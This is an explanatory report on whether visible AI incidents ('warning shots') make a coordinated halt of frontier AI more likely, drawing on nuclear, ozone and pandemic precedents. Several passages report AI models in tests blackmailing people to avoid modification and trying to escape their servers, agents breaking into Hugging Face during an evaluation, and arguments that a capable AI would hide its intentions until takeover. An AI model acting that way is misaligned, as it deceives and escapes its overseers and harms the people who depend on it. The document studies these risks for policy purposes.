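# Slowdowns triggered by AI warning shots, and the research that pays off after them

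## What are an AI warning shot and a slowdown?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which a handful of competing companies build. Some researchers fear that later systems will escape human control or help people kill on a vast scale, and some of them want development to stop until they understand the danger better. A coordinated halt, or "halt" for short, is a stop or cap on frontier development that binds several rival developers or states at once. There has never been one. Many people in AI governance, the field concerned with how companies and states should control the technology, expect that if a halt comes, it will follow a visible AI incident. On this view, stronger evidence of danger makes a halt more likely.

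The expectation is widespread enough to have attracted critics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, reports a common prediction that a limited disaster will be a "Chernobyl moment" that brings about global cooperation. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, complains that people in AI policy pitch proposals with no political support and, when challenged, answer that a coming event will change the politics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which favours an immediate halt, says people are waiting for such an event partly because of the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm its critics fear later.

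The claim is that a halt is more likely with an incident than without one, but a halt could still be unlikely either way. For example, if the chance of a halt were 1% when nothing visible goes wrong and 10% when something does (these figures are invented), the claim would be correct, and nine out of ten incidents would still pass without a halt.

### What counts as a warning shot

In this report, a warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that many people take as evidence of much larger danger from AI. It may cause harm but does not have to. Other definitions differ on this point. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue of events that changed policy on older technologies, quotes a definition that requires a global catastrophe that makes people more worried about worse ones. The catalogue reserves "fire alarm" for an event that creates common knowledge that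 it is time to act, whatever harm it does. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern says that nothing bad happens in a warning shot, since otherwise it would simply be a shot.

AI warning shots can be quite different kinds of events. In the plainest kind, an AI system, or a person using one, injures people or breaks something that others depend on. The usual parallel is the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, which killed about 30 people within three months and spread contamination across Europe. In a near miss, the harm almost happens or stays very small. For example, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, but AI Impacts judges that the harm was too small to measure.

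An alarming test result reveals dangerous behaviour in a laboratory before it has hurt anyone. AI models under test have tried to blackmail people to avoid being modified, and have tried to escape from the servers that ran them. A demonstration of capability shows what a technology can now do, without anything having failed. The standard example is the Soviet satellite Sputnik, which led Americans to speed up because they feared a rival's lead. *Warning shots*, an essay on the politics of such shocks, recounts that less than a year after the launch, the United States Congress passed a law putting billions into education, and that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

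An event can belong to more than one kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, which was both a test result and an actual harm. The kind still matters because each supports a different inference. A terrorist's misuse of an AI model would show that the model is capable and its safeguards are weak, but it would not show whether any AI system pursues aims of its own. A laboratory test can provide direct evidence on that question, but sceptics can call the set-up contrived.

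Most incidents never become warning shots. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts more than 1,200 harms and near misses in the AI Incident Database, a public register that opened in November 2020. No halt followed any of them. An incident becomes a warning shot only if people interpret it as one, which is why Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Some people could see an early sign of AI systems that manipulate people, while others saw a bug that Microsoft could patch, and many found it funny because Sydney had no means of carrying out its threats. People can also interpret a near miss as a close call or, because nothing happened, as evidence that the danger is overblown. Gwern adds that inquiries into industrial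 accidents regularly find earlier signs that staff had every incentive to ignore.

An event can also lead people to a conclusion that it hardly supports. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops, although the disease spread through cattle feed made from meat and bone and had little to do with genetic modification.

The claim about halts is hard to test if warning shots are defined by their effect on opinion. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI. He set "substantial" at more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. Because an event counts only if it persuades most sceptics, it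 is almost true by definition that warning shots make drastic policy more likely. Gwern also objects that this is circular. A fair test has to select incidents by what physically happened, and only then examine what people concluded and did.

### Whether to expect any warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shaped the early debate on AI risk, argued that a dangerous system might give no warning. A system clever enough to threaten its makers would understand that they would shut it down or retrain it if it revealed its intentions too soon, so it would behave well until it was confident of winning. If they are right, all protective work has to be done beforehand, and preparing for the aftermath of an incident is pointless.

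Kokotajlo thought, as he wrote in his post, that there is only a very narrow range of ability between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too clever to fail at a takeover. A system in that range would probably recognise its position and wait. The most likely exception he could think of was a system that has little to gain from waiting and so attempts an escape it expects to fail. He put the chance of something like this at about 5 per cent.

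A commenter on Kokotajlo's post disputed the premise that AI systems would all want to take over the world, which would make a failed takeover the only frightening event anyone saw. The commenter gave that scenario perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance, and thought it more likely that AI employees would embezzle, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert, with an occasional high-profile disaster. Developers would gradually eliminate these failures until only the patient and treacherous systems remained. Whether anyone treated the earlier failures as a warning would depend on how far people were willing to generalise from them.

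Experience with language models has since strengthened the case for partial failures. Their abilities are uneven, so a model might be expert at breaking into computers but very bad at judging whether it can get away with it. Developers also retrain and replace their models often, and a model that could lose its current goals at the next retraining has less reason to wait, so it might attempt something clumsy now. If progress is gradual and sometimes stalls, systems will also spend longer in the range of ability that Kokotajlo thought was so narrow.

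These are reasons to expect visible failures, but not necessarily clear ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answered "Maybe" in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They still hold that a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, would give no warning, so any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. They expect AI companies to exploit this. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, a company could say that the model had been too dumb to notice and that the remedy was a smarter one.

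So the disagreement has shifted from whether visible failures will come first to whether people will treat a weak system's failure as evidence about strong ones. The events of 2026 count against the strongest form of the older view, that everything will look fine until it is too late, but they cannot show what a far more capable system would do.

### Four levels of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. The term covers very different cases, from a two-week delay at one company to a treaty among great powers.

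| Level | Who decides | Whose concern it takes | What can still prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | One developer | The developer's own leaders and staff | Fear of losing ground to rivals |
| Industry agreement | Several developers | The leaders of every company that matters | Doubt that the others will comply |
| National law | A legislature or government | Officials and legislators, perhaps voters | Industry opposition, and rivals abroad who remain free |
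| International halt | Several governments | The leaders of each state with frontier developers | Doubt that other states will keep their word |

A company pause is a stop that a developer imposes on itself, so it is never a halt as defined above. An industry agreement or a national law is a halt only if it stops or caps frontier work by several rivals, so rules that only require tests or reports do not qualify.

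The column on concern is based on Oliver Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities. Guest defines a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high in the relevant audience that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". The relevant audience depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might require concern only among their leaders, whereas regulation requires it among people in government and perhaps the public too.

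This is why evidence for one level is poor evidence for the next. When a company pauses, outsiders learn that its leaders judged some risk to be worth a delay they can end whenever they like. They don't learn whether a rival would accept the same delay, or whether a legislature would impose it on both. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) found that the leading developers' safety policies do contain triggers for stricter safeguards, such as the "High" and "Critical" risk levels at OpenAI, but that these mechanisms remain internal to each company, so they don't commit any other company to act.

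Higher levels also face obstacles that alarm alone cannot remove. Guest points out that the United States and China might both understand the danger and still fail to limit training, because each would worry that the other was cheating. He adds that people who realize how dangerous advanced AI could be may also realize how useful it could be, and decide to continue despite the risk.

### How an incident could become policy

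The most widely used account of how events turn into policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who developed it in 1984 from a study of the US federal government. Kingdon thought that noticing problems, working out options and choosing between them are separate activities, which he called streams, and that they can occur in any order.

The problem stream consists of the issues competing for policymakers' attention. A dramatic event can push one of them to the front, but *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains that the attention may not last unless the event reinforces a worry people already had. The policy stream consists of proposals, which develop slowly as researchers, officials and interest groups discuss and revise them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and elected politicians. The politics stream includes the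 national mood, elections, changes of government and pressure from organised interests.

Major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. Someone still has to connect the proposal to the problem, and he called the people who wait with a proposal for a suitable problem policy entrepreneurs. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts within days or weeks, while a serious proposal can take years to develop, so the proposal usually has to exist before the event. Cairney and Zahariadis add that a problem may hold policymakers' attention only if they know that a solution already exists.

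The model supports the opening claim but also limits it. An AI incident acts mainly on the problem stream. It may also shift the public mood, but people still have to draft a law and work out how one government could check another's data centres. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as thoroughly thought out, technically viable and easy to implement, and a halt to frontier AI is hard to turn into such a proposal. Two identical incidents could therefore have very different results, depending on what people had prepared and who was in office.

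The model is a metaphor and yields no probabilities. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report a long-standing complaint that scholars use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. Of 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, only 334 applied it. Because the terms are so loosely defined, an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards by saying that the streams did or did not meet.

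Kingdon also built the model for a single government. Scholars have since extended it to the European Union and the United Nations, but an international halt would require favourable politics in every state with a frontier developer at roughly the same time. An incident that alarms one government may look to another like a rival's embarrassment.

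## Why would a visible incident make a halt more likely?

Nobody has seen the catastrophe that most worries AI researchers. The case for taking it seriously rests on theory, laboratory tests and extrapolation, which a busy minister can dismiss as science fiction. After an incident, the argument goes, the minister has to deal with a real event that affected specific people.

Institutions also react to harm more readily than to forecasts. Before an incident, a halt would be sure to cost companies money, while experts would disagree about the harm it was meant to prevent. If the halt worked, opponents could say the harm would never have happened anyway. After an incident, officials are responding to a failure that everyone has seen, so doing nothing is harder to defend.

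A visible incident can also make coordination easier. Each company or state has reason not to halt if it thinks the others are unconcerned. Most warnings reach governments one at a time, through briefings and technical papers, but news of a disaster reaches all of them in the same week, and each government knows that the others have heard it. Politicians can then at least discuss measures they would have found unthinkable a month earlier. Guest's term "risk awareness moment" describes this change in what politicians can discuss.

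There is some evidence that accidents change opinion far from where they happen. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites a Finnish survey in which favourable views of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% just after Chernobyl, while unfavourable views rose from 32% to 44%. In the United States, support fell from 62% in 2010, the year before the Fukushima accident in Japan, to 44% in 2016, although other causes could easily have contributed over those six years.

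Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a conditional version of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), he saw a "decent chance" that much more significant government action would eventually be justified, but said that this would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He added a second requirement, that people understand the danger specifically enough to write rules that might address it. An incident could meet the first requirement but not the second. If AI agents crashed a stock exchange and nobody could work out why, governments would have evidence of danger but wouldn't know which systems to restrict.

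Amodei thought the evidence could come without a disaster. Anthropic had supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and any serious incidents, partly so that legislators could use what they learned to write stricter laws later. By 10 June 2026 he thought the time for stricter laws had come, and in a new essay he wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and called for binding regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that this included a legal power for the government to block dangerous deployments. His proposal stopped short of a halt but went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

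OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, so that incident cannot have changed his mind. People who follow the technology closely can evidently change their views substantially in response to gradual evidence. The argument for warning shots applies mainly to people who don't follow it closely.

### What followed five earlier shocks

People in AI governance usually support the argument with examples from other fields. Common ones are three nuclear accidents, the hole in the ozone layer and the Covid-19 pandemic.

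The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 quickly changed American nuclear practice. About 140,000 people fled, although *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that people within 16 km received only about 0.08 millisieverts of radiation, a small fraction of what Europeans receive from natural sources each year. By December the nuclear industry had founded an institute to inspect its own plants. A presidential commission pushed the federal regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning.

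Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules but negotiated no treaty. No significant harm had crossed a border, and the United States could correct the faults by itself. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions. They could move this fast because the IAEA already employed nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member, so Cold War rivals didn't have to settle who should host the talks.

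However, the conventions only commit states to notify one another of accidents that could spread and to help when one occurs. They do not limit the construction or operation of any reactor, so the best-known example of a disaster that led quickly to a treaty is not an example of a halt.

Fukushima makes it harder to generalise from Chernobyl. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the emergency generators at the Japanese nuclear plant, and its reactors overheated. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the IAEA was ready to act, but six months later the agency's members agreed only to a non-binding action plan. One possible reason is that Fukushima did less harm abroad. Csereklyei gives estimates of its radioactive release that range from about an eighth to a third of Chernobyl's. Another possible reason is that countries had already agreed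 on the easiest measures in the two existing conventions.

The ozone treaty took much longer to reach. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol two years later.

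By that time the United Nations Environment Programme had already prepared for negotiations. DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed substitutes that it could sell at a profit, so it dropped its opposition. Even the Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty. The negotiators began with limited cuts they could tighten later, and added trade sanctions and a fund for poorer countries. This is the only one of the five cases that ended with states agreeing to give up the dangerous thing itself. The treaty came two years after the visible shock and thirteen years after the first warning.

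Covid-19 killed far more people than the other four combined, but agreement took longer. An outbreak of SARS, a related disease, had led the World Health Organization's members to strengthen their outbreak-reporting rules in 2005. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to many calls for better preparation but no new binding agreement. Governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty only in December 2021, and adopted one in 2025. The United States stayed out, no authority can enforce the treaty, and negotiators did not settle how countries would share dangerous pathogens. The World Health Organization already existed and the harm had reached every country, but rival governments were arguing over where the virus came from, and rich countries had put their own vaccine supplies first.

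National governments sometimes went much further than these treaties. After Chernobyl, Italy held a referendum in 1987 and closed all four of its nuclear plants, while Finland stopped building new ones until 2005. Germany debated nuclear power and decided in 2000 to phase it out, but a later government extended the reactors' lives. Fukushima led Germany to revive the phase-out, and it soon took about 8 gigawatts of capacity off the grid.

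The Swedish case shows why an announced halt may not be a real one. After the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum that led to a decision to abandon nuclear power by 2010. Yet the government then allowed new plants to load fuel, and it did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl. According to Csereklyei's summary of his work, the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held the referendum without Three Mile Island, but that short-term party interests largely drove the decision to hold it.

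### Five conditions, applied to an AI incident

Comparing the cases suggests five conditions that help turn a shock into an international agreement. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a security test at an American company, spreads through a widely used piece of software and disables hospital and payment systems in a dozen countries for four days.

| Condition | What the earlier cases suggest | Score for the AI incident |
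|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | The IAEA could convene rivals and draft treaties within months | Not met: no AI body has comparable expertise and trust across rival blocs |
| Clear attribution | Nobody could seriously dispute the source of Chernobyl's fallout, but governments still dispute the origin of Covid-19 | Partly met: investigators might identify the agent, but argue over whether the model, the test or a human attacker was at fault |
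| Harm across borders | Other countries left Three Mile Island to the United States | Met |
| Political alignment | Governments and a leading manufacturer came to favour the ozone treaty, while rivalry hampered the response to Covid-19 | Doubtful: states might share the fear and still want to win the race |
| A solution that is ready | Substitutes for the harmful chemicals were available by 1987 | Partly met: incident reporting is easy to propose, a verified halt is not |

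The score depends heavily on what governments are trying to agree on. A duty to warn one another when an AI system gets loose would be the nearest equivalent to the conventions after Chernobyl. The missing institution would slow governments down, but the solution would be simple and few states would lose much by accepting it. A halt would require far more alignment among states, because each would be giving up something it believes is valuable.

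The comparison with the ozone layer is discouraging because DuPont could stop making one product and sell another, whereas AI developers have no substitute for frontier systems. A halt on new training would at least let them keep selling their existing models.

The five conditions are a useful checklist, but the evidence for them is thin. With only five cases, some combination of five conditions can explain almost any result. The conditions also overlap, and political alignment is especially hard to judge independently because people tend to infer it from governments having reached an agreement. The cases also don't show how much each condition matters, or whether a very severe incident could make up for a missing one.

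A worse problem is that these cases are famous partly because they had consequences. Csereklyei mentions several nuclear incidents that rarely appear in such lists. The same kind of valve that stuck at Three Mile Island had stuck at another American plant eighteen months earlier, but the engineers' request to alert similar plants got lost in the bureaucracy. A 1975 accident at a Soviet reactor in Leningrad reportedly resembled Chernobyl, but the authorities never passed on the information. Other accidents with the same severity rating as Three Mile Island attracted little attention. Without a count of the incidents that had no consequences, nobody can say what share of incidents leads to an agreement, let alone to a halt.

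### What larger studies found

Political scientists have tried to get around this problem by studying many events at once. Thomas Birkland did much of the early work on what he called focusing events, which are sudden, harmful events that draw the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem. In *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to Deegan's *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making* (2003), Birkland looked at how congressional testimony, hearings and legislation changed after disasters over roughly thirty years.

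Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the debate in their field. What happens next depends on the field and on which groups organise around the event. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for example, public anger ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. This supports the claim that incidents attract attention, and shows that attention can lead Congress to pass a law it has argued over for years. It is weaker evidence that an incident would lead to a measure as unfamiliar as an AI halt.

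Nuclear accidents provide a closer test, because researchers can count how many reactors countries built afterwards. Makarin and his co-authors studied the 34 countries that have had a nuclear plant, and compared the yearly growth in their operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. The results vary with the statistical controls:

| Countries | Change in reactors added per country per year after Chernobyl |
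|---|---|
| All 34 | 0.3 to 0.7 fewer |
| 15 democracies | 0.7 to 1.2 fewer |
| 19 others | No clear change to 0.3 fewer |

These are large effects, given that the average country in the sample added only about 0.2 reactors a year over the whole period. But Chernobyl probably caused only part of them. The preliminary paper by Makarin and colleagues compares the years before the accident with the years after it, so its estimate may include the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s.

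Reactors also take years to build, so utilities' earlier decisions must explain much of any fall in the number of new operating reactors straight after Chernobyl. Even recent Chinese reactors, which went up quickly, took four to six years. A utility that wanted a reactor running in 1987 therefore had to begin construction by about 1983.

The German economic research institute DIW Berlin dates the decline in new reactor construction to 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand had already made large plants less attractive. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before Three Mile Island.

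Studies of construction starts avoid the problem of long building times. Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide. In some regions, the effect wore off after ten to thirty years. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States but no general effect elsewhere. An accident at Lucens in Switzerland had no worldwide effect.

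*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012) analysed a wider set of 129 countries from 1965 to 2000 and found that major accidents, including Three Mile Island, made countries substantially less likely to build reactors. The two studies reach different conclusions about Three Mile Island, perhaps because most of the countries in Fuhrmann's sample had no reactors.

His other findings are less encouraging for advocates of a halt. The effect was strongest in democracies and in states that had not previously invested in nuclear energy. Csereklyei likewise found that countries that had been building reactors tended to keep building them. If AI follows the same pattern, an incident might persuade a country without a frontier developer not to pursue frontier AI, while the leading countries, which a halt has to bind, continue.

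Three Mile Island also shows that an industry can nearly come to a standstill without a government order. Csereklyei reports nearly 100 cancelled orders in the United States after the accident and no new construction start for about thirty years, yet Congress passed no explicit law against nuclear power. Instead, reactors became much more expensive. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) attribute the rise in costs to stricter regulation, but also to labour, materials and a lack of standard designs. An AI incident could slow development in a similar way, through tougher licensing or higher insurance costs, even if proposals for a halt failed.

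Interest groups, as well as public fear, appear to have turned politicians against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Makarin and his co-authors examined more than 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills. After the accident, but not before it, members who had received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often, and the link was strongest in close votes. In Britain, members of parliament whose seats the miners' unions sponsored became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy. These are correlations, but they suggest that the accident gave existing opponents a better argument. Fossil-fuel companies stood to gain from fewer reactors. It is harder to name an equally wealthy industry that would gain from a halt to frontier AI, and some of the world's richest companies would lose by it.

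The result that casts the most doubt on this link comes from research on natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) tested whether floods, storms and other disasters led 85 countries to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk, and found no association. Governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study compared the change in these ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the number and severity of disasters in the first period, relative to what each country was used to.

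About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more or worse disasters improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. Earlier research offers one explanation, which is that countries hit by repeated disasters spend their money on recovery and have less left for prevention. Leaders also want to restore normal life quickly, which can mean going back to the old policies.

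This seriously challenges the idea that harm produces reform, but it applies only imperfectly to AI. The governments assessed themselves, and eight years is a short time to detect major reform. Floods are also a familiar danger, so a government may learn little from another one. The first large AI disaster would be new, unlike most floods, which makes Chernobyl the closer comparison.

Even so, Nohrstedt and colleagues found large differences between countries that had suffered to a similar degree. Chile's average rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed, which suggests that the scale of an AI incident would be a poor predictor of how a given government responds.

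## When does an incident fail to cause a halt, or speed up the race?

In early 2021, Nate Soares urged people working on catastrophic risks to do all they could to improve government policy on dangerous pathogens. The Covid-19 pandemic had created an opening, which he saw as a practice run for AI. By October 2022, he had decided the practice run had failed. Writing as So8res in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he argued that governments that could not act on the pandemic's warning were unlikely to act on one about AI.

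### The Covid-19 test

Soares's test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a virus by giving it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. An altered virus could escape from a laboratory, and some people suspect that Covid-19 began that way. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, adds that even a remote chance that such research had killed millions of people should have been enough to justify a ban.

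A ban also looked easy, because few scientists did this work, often with public money, and no industry depended on it. Yet Soares thought advocates had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected a halt to AI to be much harder, because it would face enormous commercial interests and the argument for it is more abstract. One commenter pointed out that the United States had paused funding for some of this research in 2014, after an uproar and without any pandemic. The pause later lapsed, and a 2021 Senate bill to make it permanent stalled.

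The test case has since changed. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a US policy, dated 20 July 2026, that prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home and abroad. Institutions that break the rules can lose their eligibility for up to five years. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that Covid-19 heightened the fears behind the policy, and that controlling privately funded research would require Congress to act.

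So Soares's example is weaker than it was in 2022, but it still supports part of his case. The restriction came more than six years after the pandemic began, and it applies only to one government's funding. An equally slow response to an AI incident could easily come too late.

Kokotajlo replied to Soares that he had heard only one viable counterargument, that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. On that view, Covid-19 is a single case, and there might be a 10% chance of sensible AI policy. Other commenters suggested the ozone treaty, the taboo on chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as cases where governments had done better. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons fit this rule because they are of little use against a modern army.

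Many states would have liked to have nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union already had them and had the power to discourage smaller countries from building their own. An AI halt would instead require the leading states to restrain themselves.

Governments sometimes respond drastically to a shock. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence might likewise use a minor AI disaster to do it. But people who want faster AI development can also prepare to use such a disaster, so the example should worry advocates of a halt as much as it encourages them.

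### Could companies slow down without a new law?

Several AI researchers objected that Soares had considered only governments. Evan Hubinger mainly hoped that a warning shot would change the behaviour of companies that already took the risk seriously, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Rohin Shah expected it to lead to more work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and to make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques.

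Two other commenters put numbers on their hopes:

| Forecaster | Steps and estimated chances | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | A warning shot occurs (under 10%); more resources go to alignment and developers become more cautious (80%); this is enough to avert catastrophe (70%) | Under 6% |
| Eli Lifland | At least one warning shot occurs (75%); people working on AI risk have a good plan (50%); they have the influence to carry it out (35%); the plan turns a doomed future into a good one (5%) | About 0.7% |

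Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but expected a strong response if one happened, while Lifland expected a warning shot but doubted that any plan would be enough. They may have differed on the likelihood partly because Lifland counted events as warning shots even if they frightened people without accurately representing the danger. The two forecasters were also answering different questions, and both said they had written quickly.

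Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, offered to bet against Larsen's 80% estimate. He expected people to blame an AI incident on one company's bad chief executive and draw no lesson about AI systems in general. That explanation would suit every other developer, since each could present itself as the responsible alternative and carry on.

### People need a way to interpret the event

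Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an incident works as a warning only for people who have already learned what it would mean. In her hypothetical example, an AI system that runs intensive-care machines decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. Several thousand people then die, in many hospitals and by different means.

The first reports might blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty software update at another. One patient's relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the common cause, much of the public would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. Some might even debate whether hospitals should have kept such patients alive. The next similar incident would then seem less surprising.

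Elmore contrasts this with her own reaction to ChatGPT, which harmed nobody. She had thought for years about whether a machine could master human language and what that would imply about its other abilities. When she saw it happen, she changed her mind about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, left her job in another field and founded PauseAI US within months. She compares her earlier thinking to a row of dominoes that needed only one push. Because nobody can predict which incident will come, she recommends teaching people a general view of the danger instead of a list of scenarios.

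*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* gives a similar account by someone who had read about AI risk for years. In 2022 the writer found Yudkowsky's warnings intellectually convincing but not very real, and did little about them. The writer later became more involved in AI safety and came to favour a more moderate view of the risk, but only an incident in 2026 made the danger feel real.

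Such accounts come from people who were unusually interested in AI, so we can't tell from them how much preparation other people need. The Finns who turned against nuclear energy after Chernobyl had not studied reactor design, but they already knew that radiation could harm them. Most people have no equally simple idea of how an AI system could harm them. Elmore's argument is therefore more persuasive for incidents with a confusing cause than for those anyone could understand from a photograph.

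### Eight criteria, applied to a pandemic

In 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt proposed eight criteria that an incident must meet to prompt an effective response. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to design a more contagious virus, releases it in a large city and starts a pandemic.

| Criterion | What it requires | The AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event could plausibly happen | Met: AI already helps more people do dangerous work on pathogens |
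| Timely | There is still time to prevent something worse | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel its effects and cannot ignore it | Met |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to be a shared moment | Met |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people who need to change their minds | Met |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI made an important difference | Probably not met |
| Producing backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Probably not met |
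| Response available | A credible policy is ready and has advocates | Met for pandemic defence, doubtful for a halt |

The pandemic would frighten people more than almost any other incident, but it could easily fail to cause a halt because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from, and even the geographic origin of the 1918 flu is unknown. Investigators would have to show both that someone had engineered the new virus and that AI had helped in an important way. The virus itself might contain no sign of AI's help.

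The best evidence would probably be the attackers' conversations with the model. But a company might have kept them only if its software had flagged them as dangerous, and software that failed to block the attackers may also have failed to flag their conversations. The attackers could also have spread their questions over several accounts and models, or run a freely available model on their own computers. A company that did find the records would have a strong motive to hide them.

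Even with a confession, the response might not target AI development. Governments would want vaccines, and researchers would use AI to design them. AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people using AI, and that better AI systems for pandemic defence were needed as quickly as possible. Governments could also choose familiar measures, such as stockpiling masks and checking sewage for new viruses. The pandemic could occupy officials for years without slowing AI research much, so the incident may not be timely.

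An AI attack on infrastructure might be easier to attribute, because investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent by how fast it works. But people have heard about cyberattacks for years. In 2021, criminals attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company stopped pumping and paid a $4.4 million ransom while drivers queued for petrol. A similar attack using AI might surprise few people, and the public might blame a foreign enemy or demand better AI for defence.

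The criteria are useful for finding the weak point in a scenario, but nobody has tested them systematically against past incidents. They may also be too strict. If an incident had a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a visceral event will often be sudden too. Meeting one criterion very strongly might also make up for meeting another only weakly. Three Mile Island, for example, harmed almost nobody, but American utilities still stopped ordering reactors.

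### Why the size of a disaster may not slow a race

Past disasters may be a bad guide because politicians were rarely in danger themselves. An essay from August 2026, *warning shots a theory*, argues that they could usually afford to wait for public outcry, whereas an AI disaster could kill them along with everyone else. According to the essay, once politicians understood this, they would treat the danger as seriously as a possible war with a rival power, without needing a catastrophe first. A commenter doubted that logic alone would move people, but thought that vivid fictional scenarios might have the same effect as a real disaster.

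David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that leaders could be afraid for their own lives and still race. Two rivals are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work that humans can. The one that deploys it first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

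Follower: F = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that the system is safe, and S is the follower's share of the benefits. D is what each side loses in a disaster, and I is the leader's investment. A player is indifferent between leading and following when L = F. The term (1 − π)D appears on both sides of that equation, so it cancels, which leaves:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

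Above this threshold, each player would rather lead than follow. D does not appear in the formula, so a worse disaster does not raise the threshold. The follower suffers as much from the leader's mistake as the leader does, so holding back makes it no safer.

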